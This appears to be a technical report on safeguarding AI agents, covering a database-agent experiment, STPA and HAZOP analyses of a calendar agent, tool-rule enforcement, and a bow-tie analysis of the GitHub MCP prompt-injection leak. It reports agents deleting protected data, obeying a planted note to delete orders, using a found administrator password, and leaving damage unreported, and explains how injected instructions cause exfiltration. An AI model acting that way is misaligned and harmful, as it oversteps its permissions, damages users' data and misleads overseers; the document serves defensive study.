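Using both barriers stopped 41 of the 53 cases, while the vendors' backup procedures undid all 53, as well as SQLite's 15. This was an easy test for the backups, because they were made just after the data was loaded and no legitimate changes followed. A real company would also have to recover the orders that customers placed after the last backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, a new administrator account that the script had created remained after the restore, so a company recovering from an accident should check its user accounts as well as its data.

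### Results of the live agents

The table below gives the share of trials with permanent loss for the four main models. The last two columns leave out trials that lost only a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored beside the original.

| Engine | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, least privilege | Original data, default account | Original data, least privilege |
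|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | n/a | 6.2% | n/a |

The choice of model affected the damage about as much as the choice of database engine. With the default account, the share of trials that ended in permanent data loss ranged from 3.0% for IBM's Granite to 16.8% for Google's Gemma.

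Agents working on Cassandra destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of trials with the default account, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and those snapshots restored everything. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which cut its loss from 15.7% to 3.9%. Recovery was attempted within seconds, so a company that noticed the loss the next morning would not get the table back this way.

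More than half of the losses with the default account (215 of 392) involved only the backup copy. In 154 of these trials, the agent followed the prompt's instruction to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In the other 61, it dropped the copy to free disk space. The shop still had its orders, but it no longer had a backup to restore them from after a later mistake.

Some of the figures also reflect the test setup. On Valkey, production data was in the database where every connection starts, so in 23 of its 57 loss trials, the agent meant to wipe staging but forgot to switch databases. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild data, but the test software cleared it before each trial. The agents also completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey. This may have kept MongoDB's losses low, but it did not protect Valkey, where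 a one-word command can wipe a database.

### Where least privilege helped

Least privilege reduced permanent loss on six of the eight engines that support it. But it greatly reduced the loss of original data only on Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands that had caused most of the damage. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, it mainly protected the backup copy or made almost no difference.

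One reason is that agents sometimes deleted a table's rows with an ordinary delete command after PostgreSQL or MySQL blocked them from emptying or dropping the table. In the disk-space task, this happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

In another task, agents had to summarise recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order. On the four engines that use the SQL query language, agents that read this note followed the instruction in 35% to 48% of trials. The least-privilege account allowed the deletion because the vendors' recipes are meant for applications that add, change and delete rows. An agent that summarises notes only needs to read them, and a read-only account would have blocked the deletion whatever the model did. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using one standard account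 for every task than against least privilege itself.

Permissions also fail if the agent can find the password to a more privileged account. The experiment included an administrator's password in a production table, and one task was designed to tempt agents to use it. In that task's 288 trials, no agent saw or used the password, but in 127 of them the agent guessed at other accounts instead. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines what fault-injection tests of agents can prove, similarly distinguishes information that was available to an agent from information that reached it in time. Across all least-privilege trials, 106 agents saw the password and 24 used it, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account did not permit.

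Agents also could not be relied on to report what they had damaged. In at least 149 of the 739 damaging trials (20%), the agent left no usable account of the damage. In 123 of those 149, it wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. The true number may be higher, because only the reports flagged by software were reread. Lemkin's agent was also wrong about whether its damage could be undone. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. To find out what to restore, a company should compare the database with an earlier copy.

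### How far the results apply

All six models were small enough to run on a laptop, and companies often use much stronger ones. Kaya and colleagues saw no clear effect of size within this range, but they ran that comparison only once. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from tests of 13 models on coding tasks with risky shortcuts. On the tasks with a harmless request and no attacker, Qwen3.5-9B, which Kaya and colleagues also used, caused harm in 75.0% of the runs that counted, compared with 60.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.6% for GPT-5.4. These tasks were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work, but they suggest that using a stronger model reduces such mistakes and doesn't eliminate them.

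A company cannot use the loss rates from Kaya and colleagues to predict what its own agent will do, because the tendency to take unwanted actions has both risen and fallen in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates were low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of the model's output, according to which it had cleared database tables by mistakenly running destructive tests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that this later model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

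The number of trials also makes the results look more precise than they are. Each percentage in the table of live agents comes from about 432 trials, but these repeated only 12 tasks, each in three wordings. Repeated runs nearly always ended the same way. If each task counts once, the improvement from least privilege is not statistically significant on any engine. Cassandra's 0% is likewise closer to a result from 12 independent trials than from 432.

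Only three of the seven hypotheses met the thresholds that the authors had registered:

- **The vendors' backups reduce permanent loss.** The scripted mistakes supported this clearly.
- **Least privilege prevents more damage than a denylist.** This held for one of nine classes of mistake, changes to a table's structure, where the definition of the account guaranteed it.
- **Attempted damage varies more between engines than between models.** The spread between engines was 4.1 times as large, but the measure counted deletions that the tasks had asked for. On the five engines that every main model could operate, the ratio fell to 0.44, which points the other way.

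The researchers chose several important analyses after seeing the first results. The live trials had stored no recovery results, so the researchers replayed the losses on Cassandra and ClickHouse to see what those engines could restore. They also separated original data from the backup copy. Both steps were reasonable, but the low figures for Cassandra and ClickHouse depend on the replays.

The authors develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sell a commercial product. Their connector for agents relies on the database's own read-only mode, so they stood to benefit from a result that clearly favored permissions over denylists. They did not report such a result, and they published their records and code for others to check. One weakness is that they did not report the human audit they had planned for the automatic scoring, because they had not documented it well enough.

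These problems affect some findings much more than others. Dropping a table in MySQL is final whether a script, a person or the latest model sends the command, and Cassandra takes its snapshot whoever sends it. An account with permission to delete rows can delete the wrong ones, and a backup that the agent can delete may disappear with the data. An engineer can confirm these mechanisms in an afternoon. The loss rates, the response to the planted note, the use of the found password and the missing reports all depend on how the model behaves, so a company would have to measure them again for its own agent.

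### Testing limits and recovery separately

A safeguard may limit damage without helping a company recover. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, demonstrated this for interrupted tool calls, which caused the refund agent's double payment. Xu crashed an agent's software just after the outside system had carried out an action but before the software had recorded it. One version of the software relied on idempotency, meaning that the outside system recognises a repeated request and does not carry it out twice. In 100 such crashes, this version produced no duplicates, but it could never determine whether the action had happened without a separate step that checked with the outside system. Without that step, the retailer would not pay a customer twice, but it might not know whether it had paid at all.

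The database results also show that limiting permissions and restoring data are separate safeguards. In Cassandra, agents using a least-privilege account could still empty a table, but a snapshot restored the data. In PostgreSQL, the account's restrictions stopped agents from dropping the backup copy but could not bring back a row they had deleted.

A company can test each safeguard on a copy of its system. To test the limits, an engineer logs in with the agent's credentials, tries destructive commands, including deleting the backups, and checks which ones succeed. To test recovery, the engineer damages the copy, restores it and records how long that takes and what is still missing. Grigorev now automates part of the recovery test. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This would reveal a backup that does not work, but not whether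 the agent can delete it, so he also keeps backups outside Terraform's control.

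## Rules for a calendar agent derived with STPA

Permissions cannot stop an agent from using an allowed command in the wrong way, as the database experiment showed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. In it, an imaginary agent resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools: list_events returns every event with its details, update_event changes an event, and send_email sends an email.

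The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease from noon to 1 p.m. The agent points out that a work meeting with Bob starts at noon and offers to move it to 3 p.m. The user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change, and the email reveals the medical appointment.

The harm came from combining two tools, one that brought private data into the model's context and another that sent it out. Nobody attacked the agent, no tool malfunctioned, and the agent was allowed to make every call. STPA suits such cases because analysts use it to identify when an ordinary command becomes harmful. Doshi and colleagues use a shortened version, but this agent is small enough to analyze using all four steps.

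### Losses and hazards

In STPA, the analyst first asks what each stakeholder values and restates each value as a loss. Doshi and colleagues name the user's privacy and the attendees' wish for timely news. They also warn that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, which suggests a third loss.

- L1: Somebody learns private information that the user wanted to keep from them.
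- L2: An attendee misses a meeting or wastes time because of outdated information.
- L3: The user loses an important meeting or the record of it.

Leveson and Thomas write each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses. A hazard should not name a faulty component or a cause, so "the model misjudges the title" does not qualify. It should also be something the designers can control. For example, they can control what Bob's email contains but not whether he reads it.

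- H1: The calendar system discloses event details to somebody who is not entitled to them [L1].
- H2: The attendees' information differs from the calendar [L2].
- H3: The calendar lacks an event that the user needs, or shows it at a time the user has not accepted [L2, L3].

Inverting each hazard gives a first safety constraint. H1 becomes "The system must disclose event details only to people who are entitled to them." A constraint can also specify how the system must respond if a hazard occurs. For example, if attendees have outdated information, the system must detect this and correct it before the meeting. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, because analysts may then overlook better ones.

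### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure.

```
User
   ↓ calendar edits, approvals      ↑ questions, reports
Agent (language model and software)
   ├── Calendar
   │      ↓ update_event            ↑ list_events, confirmations
   └── Attendees
          ↓ send_email              ↑ no feedback
```

The diagram shows that none of the three tools reads incoming mail, so if Bob replies that he is busy at 3 p.m., the agent will not find out. Doshi and colleagues see negotiation over email as an advantage of using an agent, but this agent can only send messages. The diagram also separates the choice of a new meeting time from the wording of the email, two decisions that are easy to confuse. The user approved only the new time.

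### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to ask how each command could create a hazard. A command that is safe in one context can be hazardous in another, as when the Mars Polar Lander's software shut off the engines in mid-air.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) divides an unsafe control action into five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. In the example, the agent (source) gives (type) a send_email command (command) that mentions the medical appointment when the recipient is not attending it (context), which leads to H1 (link to a hazard).

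| Type | send_email | update_event |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves a meeting but does not email an attendee [H2] | The user approves a new time but the agent leaves the meeting where it was [H3] |
| Given | The email contains details of an event that the recipient is not attending [H1] | The agent moves a meeting without approval [H3], or writes the private reason into a description that attendees can read [H1] |
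| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The email announces a new time before the calendar has accepted it, or goes out after the old start time [H2] | The agent moves the meeting when attendees are already on their way [H2] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent emails some attendees and then stops [H2] | The agent moves only part of a weekly series [H3] |

The last row is meant for continuous commands, such as braking. It applies here only if the analyst treats notifying everyone or moving a whole series as one action.

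The private reason in the description is easy to overlook. Shared calendars often show an event's description to everyone attending, so the agent could reveal the appointment without sending an email.

### Loss scenarios and constraints

The fourth step is to ask why the agent would give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might still fail. The leak has several possible explanations:

- The agent's process model is wrong. The tool returns all events together, with nothing to show who may see each one, so the model treats the appointment as ordinary information.
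- The instructions are wrong. The prompt tells the agent to explain every change, and the appointment is the true explanation.
- Feedback is missing. The user never sees the draft and cannot correct it.

Other scenarios lead to different losses. An email might go to an old address without anyone noticing. The calendar might fail to respond, and the agent might conclude that the afternoon is free. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) would have the agent distinguish a failed lookup from one that found nothing. If the agent lacks information it needs, it should decline to act or pass the decision to a person.

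New analysts can get stuck on this step, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios. The structure also helps reviewers find gaps.

The scenarios lead to more precise constraints:

- The agent may share details of an event only with people attending it, unless the user approves the exact text. This applies to emails and to event descriptions [H1].
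- The system must notify each attendee once, after the calendar confirms a change and before the old start time [H2].
- The system must tell the user if a notification fails [H2].
- The agent must have approval before it moves a meeting, and must change nothing after a failed lookup [H3].

Doshi and colleagues follow the handbook in their first step, which derives losses from stakeholders' values. They then identify the behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements, without a control structure, a table of unsafe control actions or loss scenarios. Their first requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Their second is that the agent promptly notify all other attendees after every update.

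These requirements cover the leak and the missing email, but not unapproved moves, failed lookups or undelivered emails. That is enough to illustrate the approach in a five-page paper, but a company that took the same shortcut would need another way to find hazards like the last three.

### The same email in a HAZOP study

IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the current international guide to HAZOP, covers defining the study, preparing for it, running the team's sessions and documenting the results. The team first states the intention of the email call, such as "After a change, the agent sends each attendee one email with the meeting's title, place and new time." It then applies each guide word to this sentence.

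| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | An attendee gets no email | The agent reaches its limit on steps | The attendee comes at the old time |
| More | An attendee gets several emails | The agent retries after a timeout | The attendee is unsure which time is right |
| As well as | The email also gives the private reason | The model tries to be helpful | Colleagues learn of the appointment |
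| Other than | The email goes to a different Bob | The model picks the wrong address | A stranger gets the details and Bob gets none |
| Early | The email goes out before the calendar accepts the change | The agent makes the calls in the wrong order | The announced time may be wrong |
| Late | The email goes out after the old start time | The agent waits for another task | Attendees have already arrived |

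"As well as" fits the leak better than "more", because "more" refers to quantity and "as well as" to something extra.

HAZOP finds the leak quickly and needs no control structure. Its guide words also reveal duplicate emails and emails to the wrong Bob, which the STPA table does not list. STPA found problems outside the email call, such as the missing replies and the leak through the event description. A HAZOP study of every call might find some of these too.

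The two methods differ more when the intended behavior is wrong. If the agent is designed to explain why each meeting moved, an email that mentions the appointment follows the design, so there is no deviation to find. A good team might question the design anyway, but STPA leads analysts to do so because it starts from the losses. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that specified functions are safe.

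Anyone who already knows about the leak will find it with either method, so the example can show the questions an analyst asks with each method, but not which method finds more hazards in practice.

### Whether AI teams can do the analysis

Rismani and colleagues wrote a guideline called PHASE to help people without training in system safety apply STPA to AI. They developed it by analysing three systems: one that gives early warning when premature babies develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection; an algorithm that sets insulin doses; and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. STPA's steps needed only a few adaptations. PHASE suggests four to six losses, two to six hazards and a first diagram with three or four controllers and controlled processes.

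The sepsis warning shows why the diagram matters. Doctors are at the top of the control structure when they may ignore the alarm, which is then feedback, but if the hospital requires them to use the warning system, the system is above them and the alarm becomes a command. A calendar agent changes position in the same way when the user stops approving each move and only hears about moves afterwards.

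The analyses also found hazards outside the model. The lead author identified 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data for image models. Many were coordination failures, such as one team giving another its filtering requirements too late.

There is little evidence about how well PHASE works for its intended users. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their feedback led to clearer wording. Rismani and colleagues also taught the method in a course and in workshops, but they do not report how many hazards the participants found or whether different teams found the same ones. They acknowledge that the analyst's views affect the result and that none of the three systems was an agent.

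The work also takes time. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three image-model analyses, which also drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. A second reader is useful for catching errors like the one in the published sepsis example, where a missing "not" makes compliance with privacy regulations a hazard.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends that AI developers start with a narrow pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

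### From a requirement to an enforceable rule

Software cannot check whether an email contains only "essential" details. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a specification that refers to data and tool calls.

The first specification, SPEC1, restricts information flow. All details of an event must be kept private from non-attendees. Anything the agent derives from those details is at least as private, although the user may confirm privacy labels. Every email must leave out data that must be kept private from its recipient.

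One way to implement this is to give each item x a set R(x) of people who may see it. Text derived from several items may go only to people who are in all of their sets:

R(email) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

The software allows an email to person p only if p is in R(email). The work meeting has the set {user, Bob}, and the medical appointment has {user}. An email that draws on both has the intersection, {user}, so the software blocks it from going to Bob. This check does not depend on detecting that the appointment is sensitive, whereas a second language model reading the email would have to detect that, and might fail or block harmless messages.

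It is hard to tell which items the email draws on. Anything in a model's context can influence what it writes, so it is safest to assume that the email draws on all of it. But the software would then block every email to Bob, because list_events puts every event in the context, including the medical appointment. Doshi and colleagues suggest masking unrelated events before the agent writes the email. Alternatively, ordinary code could fill in a template from the meeting's own record.

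The second specification, SPEC2, says that the agent must send one email to every attendee directly after each update_event call. To enforce this, software could keep a list of attendees who are still waiting for an email and refuse other calls until the list is empty. But refusing calls cannot make the agent send the emails, so if the agent stops after the update, the software has to send a standard notice itself or alert the user.

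The specifications can also conflict. Suppose the agent moves the meeting and drafts an email that mentions the appointment. SPEC1 then blocks the email that SPEC2 requires, so the calendar has changed but Bob does not know. An engineer has to plan for this, for example by letting the agent redraft once and then sending the standard notice. SPEC2 should also apply only after the calendar confirms an update. As written, it covers every update call, so a rejected change could lead to emails announcing a time that is not in the calendar.

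### Four tiers and three labels

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers.

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The software refuses the action | Private data flows into an email |
| Mustlist | The software requires the action | Each attendee gets an email after an update |
| Allowlist | The software permits the action without asking | The agent sends the first confirmation to each attendee after an update |
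| Confirmation | The software asks the user | The agent wants to include private information |

The tiers let a company choose how much autonomy to give the agent. It might require confirmation for emails to outsiders but not to colleagues. However, people who receive too many confirmation requests stop paying attention to them. Doshi and colleagues also suggest a cautious policy that blocks any email after list_events. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block the notifications required by SPEC2 whenever the agent has used list_events to find the conflict.

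*Agentao* (2026) describes software that similarly decides before each tool call whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. This decision has no equivalent of the mustlist. To handle conflicting rules, Agentao denies some operations before it considers the ordinary rules, and it does not let a broad permission override a restriction set for a particular task.

Such rules need reliable information about tools and data. MCP currently offers only a few optional annotations and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would require every MCP server to supply at least three labels:

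- **Capabilities:** whether a tool can read, write, execute and so on.
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive.
- **Trust level:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted.

Software could then block any flow of private data to a tool that writes to an outside service. It could ask the user about data labeled "unsure", such as a title that may contain personal information. But a simple "private" label is too crude for SPEC1, because the meeting's details should be hidden from outsiders but not from Bob. The proposed scheme allows additional labels, so the calendar could supply a list of permitted readers.

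### What the Alloy check proved

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Their model contains the steps of a run, the tools and the messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. They then used the Alloy Analyzer, which searches for cases that break a stated rule, to look for sequences that end in a leak.

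It quickly found some without the policies, but none with the policies and confirmation steps. Safe sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without a leak. This matters because a policy that blocked everything would also prevent every leak.

The search was bounded, meaning that it covered every case up to a set size. With a limit of ten steps and four events, for example, it would miss a leak that needs eleven steps. Bounded searches are still useful because many design errors appear in small cases. However, Doshi and colleagues do not give the bound, and their conclusion that violations "cannot occur with the given tools" is stronger than a bounded search supports.

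The search used no language model and covered every sequence the formal model allowed, including ones an agent would rarely choose. The result therefore does not depend on which language model a company uses, unlike the loss rates in the database experiment. However, the result concerns a design, and the software that would enforce the rules did not yet exist.

### How far the guarantees extend

The guarantees hold only if the labels are correct. If the calendar wrongly lists Bob as attending the medical appointment, the software will allow its details to be sent to him. A company can check the labels on its own tools. For other tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted suppliers or requiring certification.

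The task also has to be narrow. Attendee lists are a workable guide to who may see a calendar event, but an assistant that writes to clients about any subject has no such list. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with specific tasks because precise safety requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents.

A rule can also work perfectly and still miss a hazard. SPEC1 restricts emails, so on its own it does not stop the agent from writing the medical reason in the meeting's description. The Alloy check finds violations only of the properties that engineers give it, so it can miss hazards they did not think of.

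Finally, every call has to pass through the checking software. At PocketOS, the agent found a token and sent its own request to the cloud provider. A calendar agent that could also run code and read an email password might bypass the rules in the same way.

Doshi and colleagues report no field trial. They plan to build the policy engine and measure how many risky interactions it covers, how often it interrupts users and how much it reduces usefulness. Until someone measures these things, the only support for the approach is its design and one small example.

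### Later systems for enforcing tool rules

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) supports enforcing rules outside the model. In tests of three models, explicit lists of permitted tools did not reliably stop the models from calling other tools. A proxy between the agent and its MCP tools hid forbidden tools and checked each call, which reduced unauthorised calls to 0%. The proxy would not have prevented the calendar leak, because the agent was allowed to use all three tools.

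Preventing that leak requires a rule about combinations of actions. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub, a service for sharing code. The software permits each action separately but blocks the sequence because private data could reach an outside service. Because the rule is based on the order of the calls, it would also block a harmless update unless somebody had written an exception.

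*Sapien* (2026) describes a language for more detailed rules. Its software permits a call only if the calls so far and the new one form the start of an allowed sequence. Policies can compare values from different steps, so a rule could require each email to go to an attendee of the event that the agent has just moved. But an agent that stops after the update has still produced the start of an allowed sequence, so this check alone does not ensure that Bob gets his email. Sapien can also use a language model to judge conditions written in ordinary language, but those judgements may be wrong.

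*APPA* (2026) combines both kinds of rule. It tracks who may receive the data and keeps a log of earlier actions, so a rule can require or forbid a previous step. It also accepts tools with incomplete labels, which makes it easier for a company to adopt gradually.

False labels remain a problem, and deliberate attacks exploit trust in tool lists and descriptions. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* relies on an uncompromised list of tools and does not defend against malicious tool descriptions. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes that the claims for another system, ChainCaps, apply only to trusted manifests, the files that describe what tools do.

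Testing is also difficult. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies rules about sequences to existing security benchmarks and examines whether they contain enough information for a meaningful test. Because the study is offline, it can show whether a monitor detects a harmful sequence but not how a live agent would respond to being blocked.

The rules also need maintenance as models, tools and policies change. Song gives every rule a permanent number that tests and runtime policies refer to, so a team can rerun the relevant tests after a change. Song offers no proofs or controlled experiment, but the numbering would work well with STPA's links between constraints, hazards and losses. If a developer wants to remove an annoying confirmation request, those links show which loss it was meant to prevent.

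## Barriers against a data leak through a connected tool

The calendar agent leaked private data by accident. An outsider can cause the same kind of leak on purpose by planting instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a bug report. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the outside content as one stream of text and does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest.

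Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which a hostile bug report causes an agent to leak data through the official connector between agents and GitHub. The case suits a bow-tie diagram because a company can put many barriers between the bug report and the leak, each with a different weakness.

### The GitHub case

GitHub stores code in repositories, and anyone can post an issue, usually a bug report or a request, on a public one. Researchers at Invariant Labs set up a test account with a simple game in a public repository and personal projects in private ones. They then posted an issue on the game's repository that asked for details about the game's author.

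In one test, researchers planted an issue containing instructions for an agent in a public code repository. Playing the account's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and a salary.

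Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs, which sells products that defend against such attacks, gives no success rate for this one. An engineer can still check the mechanism without trusting the company's figures, because the owner's token permitted every call. As with the calendar agent, the harm came from combining permitted calls, a pattern that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes as tool chain abuse.

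The connector had no bug, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. GitHub has since added partial safeguards. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking passwords and keys. It warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data, such as the salary. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues. It also introduced an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the public repository and so would have hidden an outsider's issue.

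DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* quotes the developer Simon Willison, who calls the underlying problem a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. This combination is the hazard, and the planted GitHub issue only triggers it. A company cannot control what strangers write, but it can remove one of the three conditions.

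### Drawing the bow-tie

Touzet and colleagues explain that the left side of a bow-tie is a fault tree and the right side is an event tree, which branches into the possible consequences. Here the central event is "private data leaves the company".

```
THREATS                                                   CONSEQUENCES

An outsider plants instructions ───┐                  ┌── Thieves use leaked keys
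The agent shares data by mistake ──┼── PRIVATE DATA ──┼── Customers suffer harm
A thief steals a supplier's token ─┘    LEAVES THE    └── Rivals read the code

COMPANY

          preventive barriers                   recovery barriers
```

*Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, warns analysts not to list failed barriers as causes. Analysts therefore don't list "the filter missed the issue" as a threat, because a weak filter causes no leak until somebody writes a hostile issue. They record the weakness beside the filter as an escalation factor, which the UK CAA's *How does bowtie work* defines as a reason why a control may fail or become less effective.

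The table shows the preventive barriers against planted instructions.

| Barrier | What it does | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown mode | Hides outsiders' content from the agent | The team turns it off because the agent has to sort outsiders' bug reports |
| Removal of hidden text | Strips text that people cannot see | The attacker writes in plain sight |
| Injection detector | Blocks text that resembles an attack | The attacker rewords the text |
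| Narrow token | Gives the agent no access to private repositories | The task needs private code, or the agent finds another token |
| One repository per session | Refuses calls to a second repository | The agent keeps data in its memory or sends it by email |
| Approval of each call | Lets the user refuse | The user chooses "Always Allow" |
| Secret scan | Blocks passwords and keys on their way out | The data is not a password or key, or a user bypasses the block |

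Several of these weaknesses come from ordinary work. GitHub's documentation lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the reasons to turn lockdown mode off, if the workflow has other safety controls. *The Perils of Agency*, a 2026 study of developers of agentic products, had participants draw bow-tie diagrams of their own risks and asked what tradeoffs each preventive control had required. Any team would do well to ask this, because people are more likely to switch off a barrier that gets in their way.

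The barriers also differ in how many threats they cover. Lockdown mode and injection detectors do not stop an agent from sharing data by mistake. A thief with a supplier's token can get the data without using the agent, which bypasses those two barriers as well as the approval request and the secret scan. Narrow tokens help against prompt injection, agent mistakes and stolen tokens, provided that the company also restricts the tokens it gives to suppliers.

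Recovery barriers are on the right of the diagram.

| Barrier | What it limits | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking leaked keys | Thieves' access to other systems | Nobody knows which keys leaked, or a thief uses them first |
| Deleting the pull request | The number of people who see the data | Somebody has already copied it |
| Warning customers | Harm that customers could prevent | The company cannot tell whose data leaked |

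Recovery is harder after a data leak than after a database deletion. PocketOS got its data back, but a company cannot take back a salary figure or a trade secret that a stranger has read. It can revoke a leaked key, but for most other data it has to rely on the preventive barriers.

### Who owns each part

A company that records "prompt injection" as a risk will probably assign it to the security team. Politano's *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* argues that prompt injection is a cause and that a risk register should separate causes from events and impacts. In the GitHub case, the event is the publication of private data, and the impact might be a fine or the loss of a customer.

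Politano assigns each part to a different owner. Engineering and security teams own the technical causes, so they would manage the token and lockdown mode. The business unit that uses the agent owns the event. Senior management and the board decide how much loss the company will tolerate. This makes the business unit accountable for letting one agent read both private code and issues written by strangers. The security team can make that access safer, but it may not know whether the business needs it.

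The best-known list of causes is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community of security experts. More than 100 people contributed, and the reviewers included representatives of the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission. At least two entries apply to the GitHub case. The planted issue caused "agent goal hijack", and the agent's use of a pull request to publish private data was "tool misuse and exploitation". The broad token may also count as "identity and privilege abuse". A register organised by these entries could therefore count one leak three times, whereas Politano's register lists one event with three causes.

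The OWASP list is useful as a checklist for the left side of the bow-tie diagram. A company cannot use it to work out what a leak would cost or who should be accountable for it.

Politano also distinguishes data exfiltration, where data leaves the company, from data leakage, where somebody inside the company receives data without authorisation. The calendar agent's email to colleagues was leakage, and the GitHub pull request was exfiltration. But the pull request also fits Politano's definition of "unauthorized execution", which covers agents redirected by hostile input. Since the scheme allows only one main event per incident, a company would need a rule for incidents that fit more than one definition, such as choosing the event closest to the loss.

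### Filters and adaptive attackers

Suppose that 200 hostile items reach an agent each year. An injection detector misses 10% of them, so 20 get through. A check on outgoing data then misses 5% of those 20, which leaves one leak:

200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 leak per year

The figures are invented, but the calculation is a common way to combine barriers. One leak per year is an average. If each of the year's 200 items has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, the chance of a year without one is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A year without a leak is therefore weak evidence that the barriers work better than expected.

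The calculation also assumes that the barriers are independent, so that the outgoing check misses only 5% of the items the detector missed. Those items may be the hardest to catch. If the check misses half of them, the company has ten leaks a year.

Miss rates measured on a fixed set of examples are unreliable against an adaptive attacker, who chooses what to send. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can tailor attacks to a particular defence. Suppose the hundredth item gets through. The attacker sees the private data in a public pull request and uses the same wording for the remaining hundred items. Filters that missed that wording once will probably miss it again, so the company could have 101 leaks that year instead of one. An attacker with a copy of the filters could find a wording that works before sending anything.

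Engineers face the same problem in physical systems. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) notes that cyber attackers can target the barriers, for example by disabling alarms. Unlike a flood, which may also damage several barriers at once, an attacker can look for the weakest one.

A rule that blocks the data path, by contrast, works regardless of how the attacker words the hostile items or how many there are. For example, if the agent's token cannot open private repositories, GitHub refuses the request even when an attacker's issue causes the agent to make it. The information-flow rules for the calendar agent rely on the same principle.

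Such a rule fails when it does not cover every path data can take out. *MATRA* (2026), which models attacks on the agent software OpenClaw, gives an example. A sandbox with limited network access stopped commands from sending data out, but the agent could still leak data through messages or through formatted text, which can send data to an outside server when an app displays it. Invariant Labs' sample rule has a similar gap because it compares the repositories named in successive GitHub calls. It would stop the pull request but not an email. It would also stop legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one repository to another.

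Filters and path rules therefore need different tests. For a filter, the company should hire testers who keep changing their attacks. For a path rule, engineers should list every path by which data could leave, try each one, and repeat the tests whenever somebody adds a tool. Filters are still useful on paths the business has to leave open, such as an agent's emails to customers about their orders.

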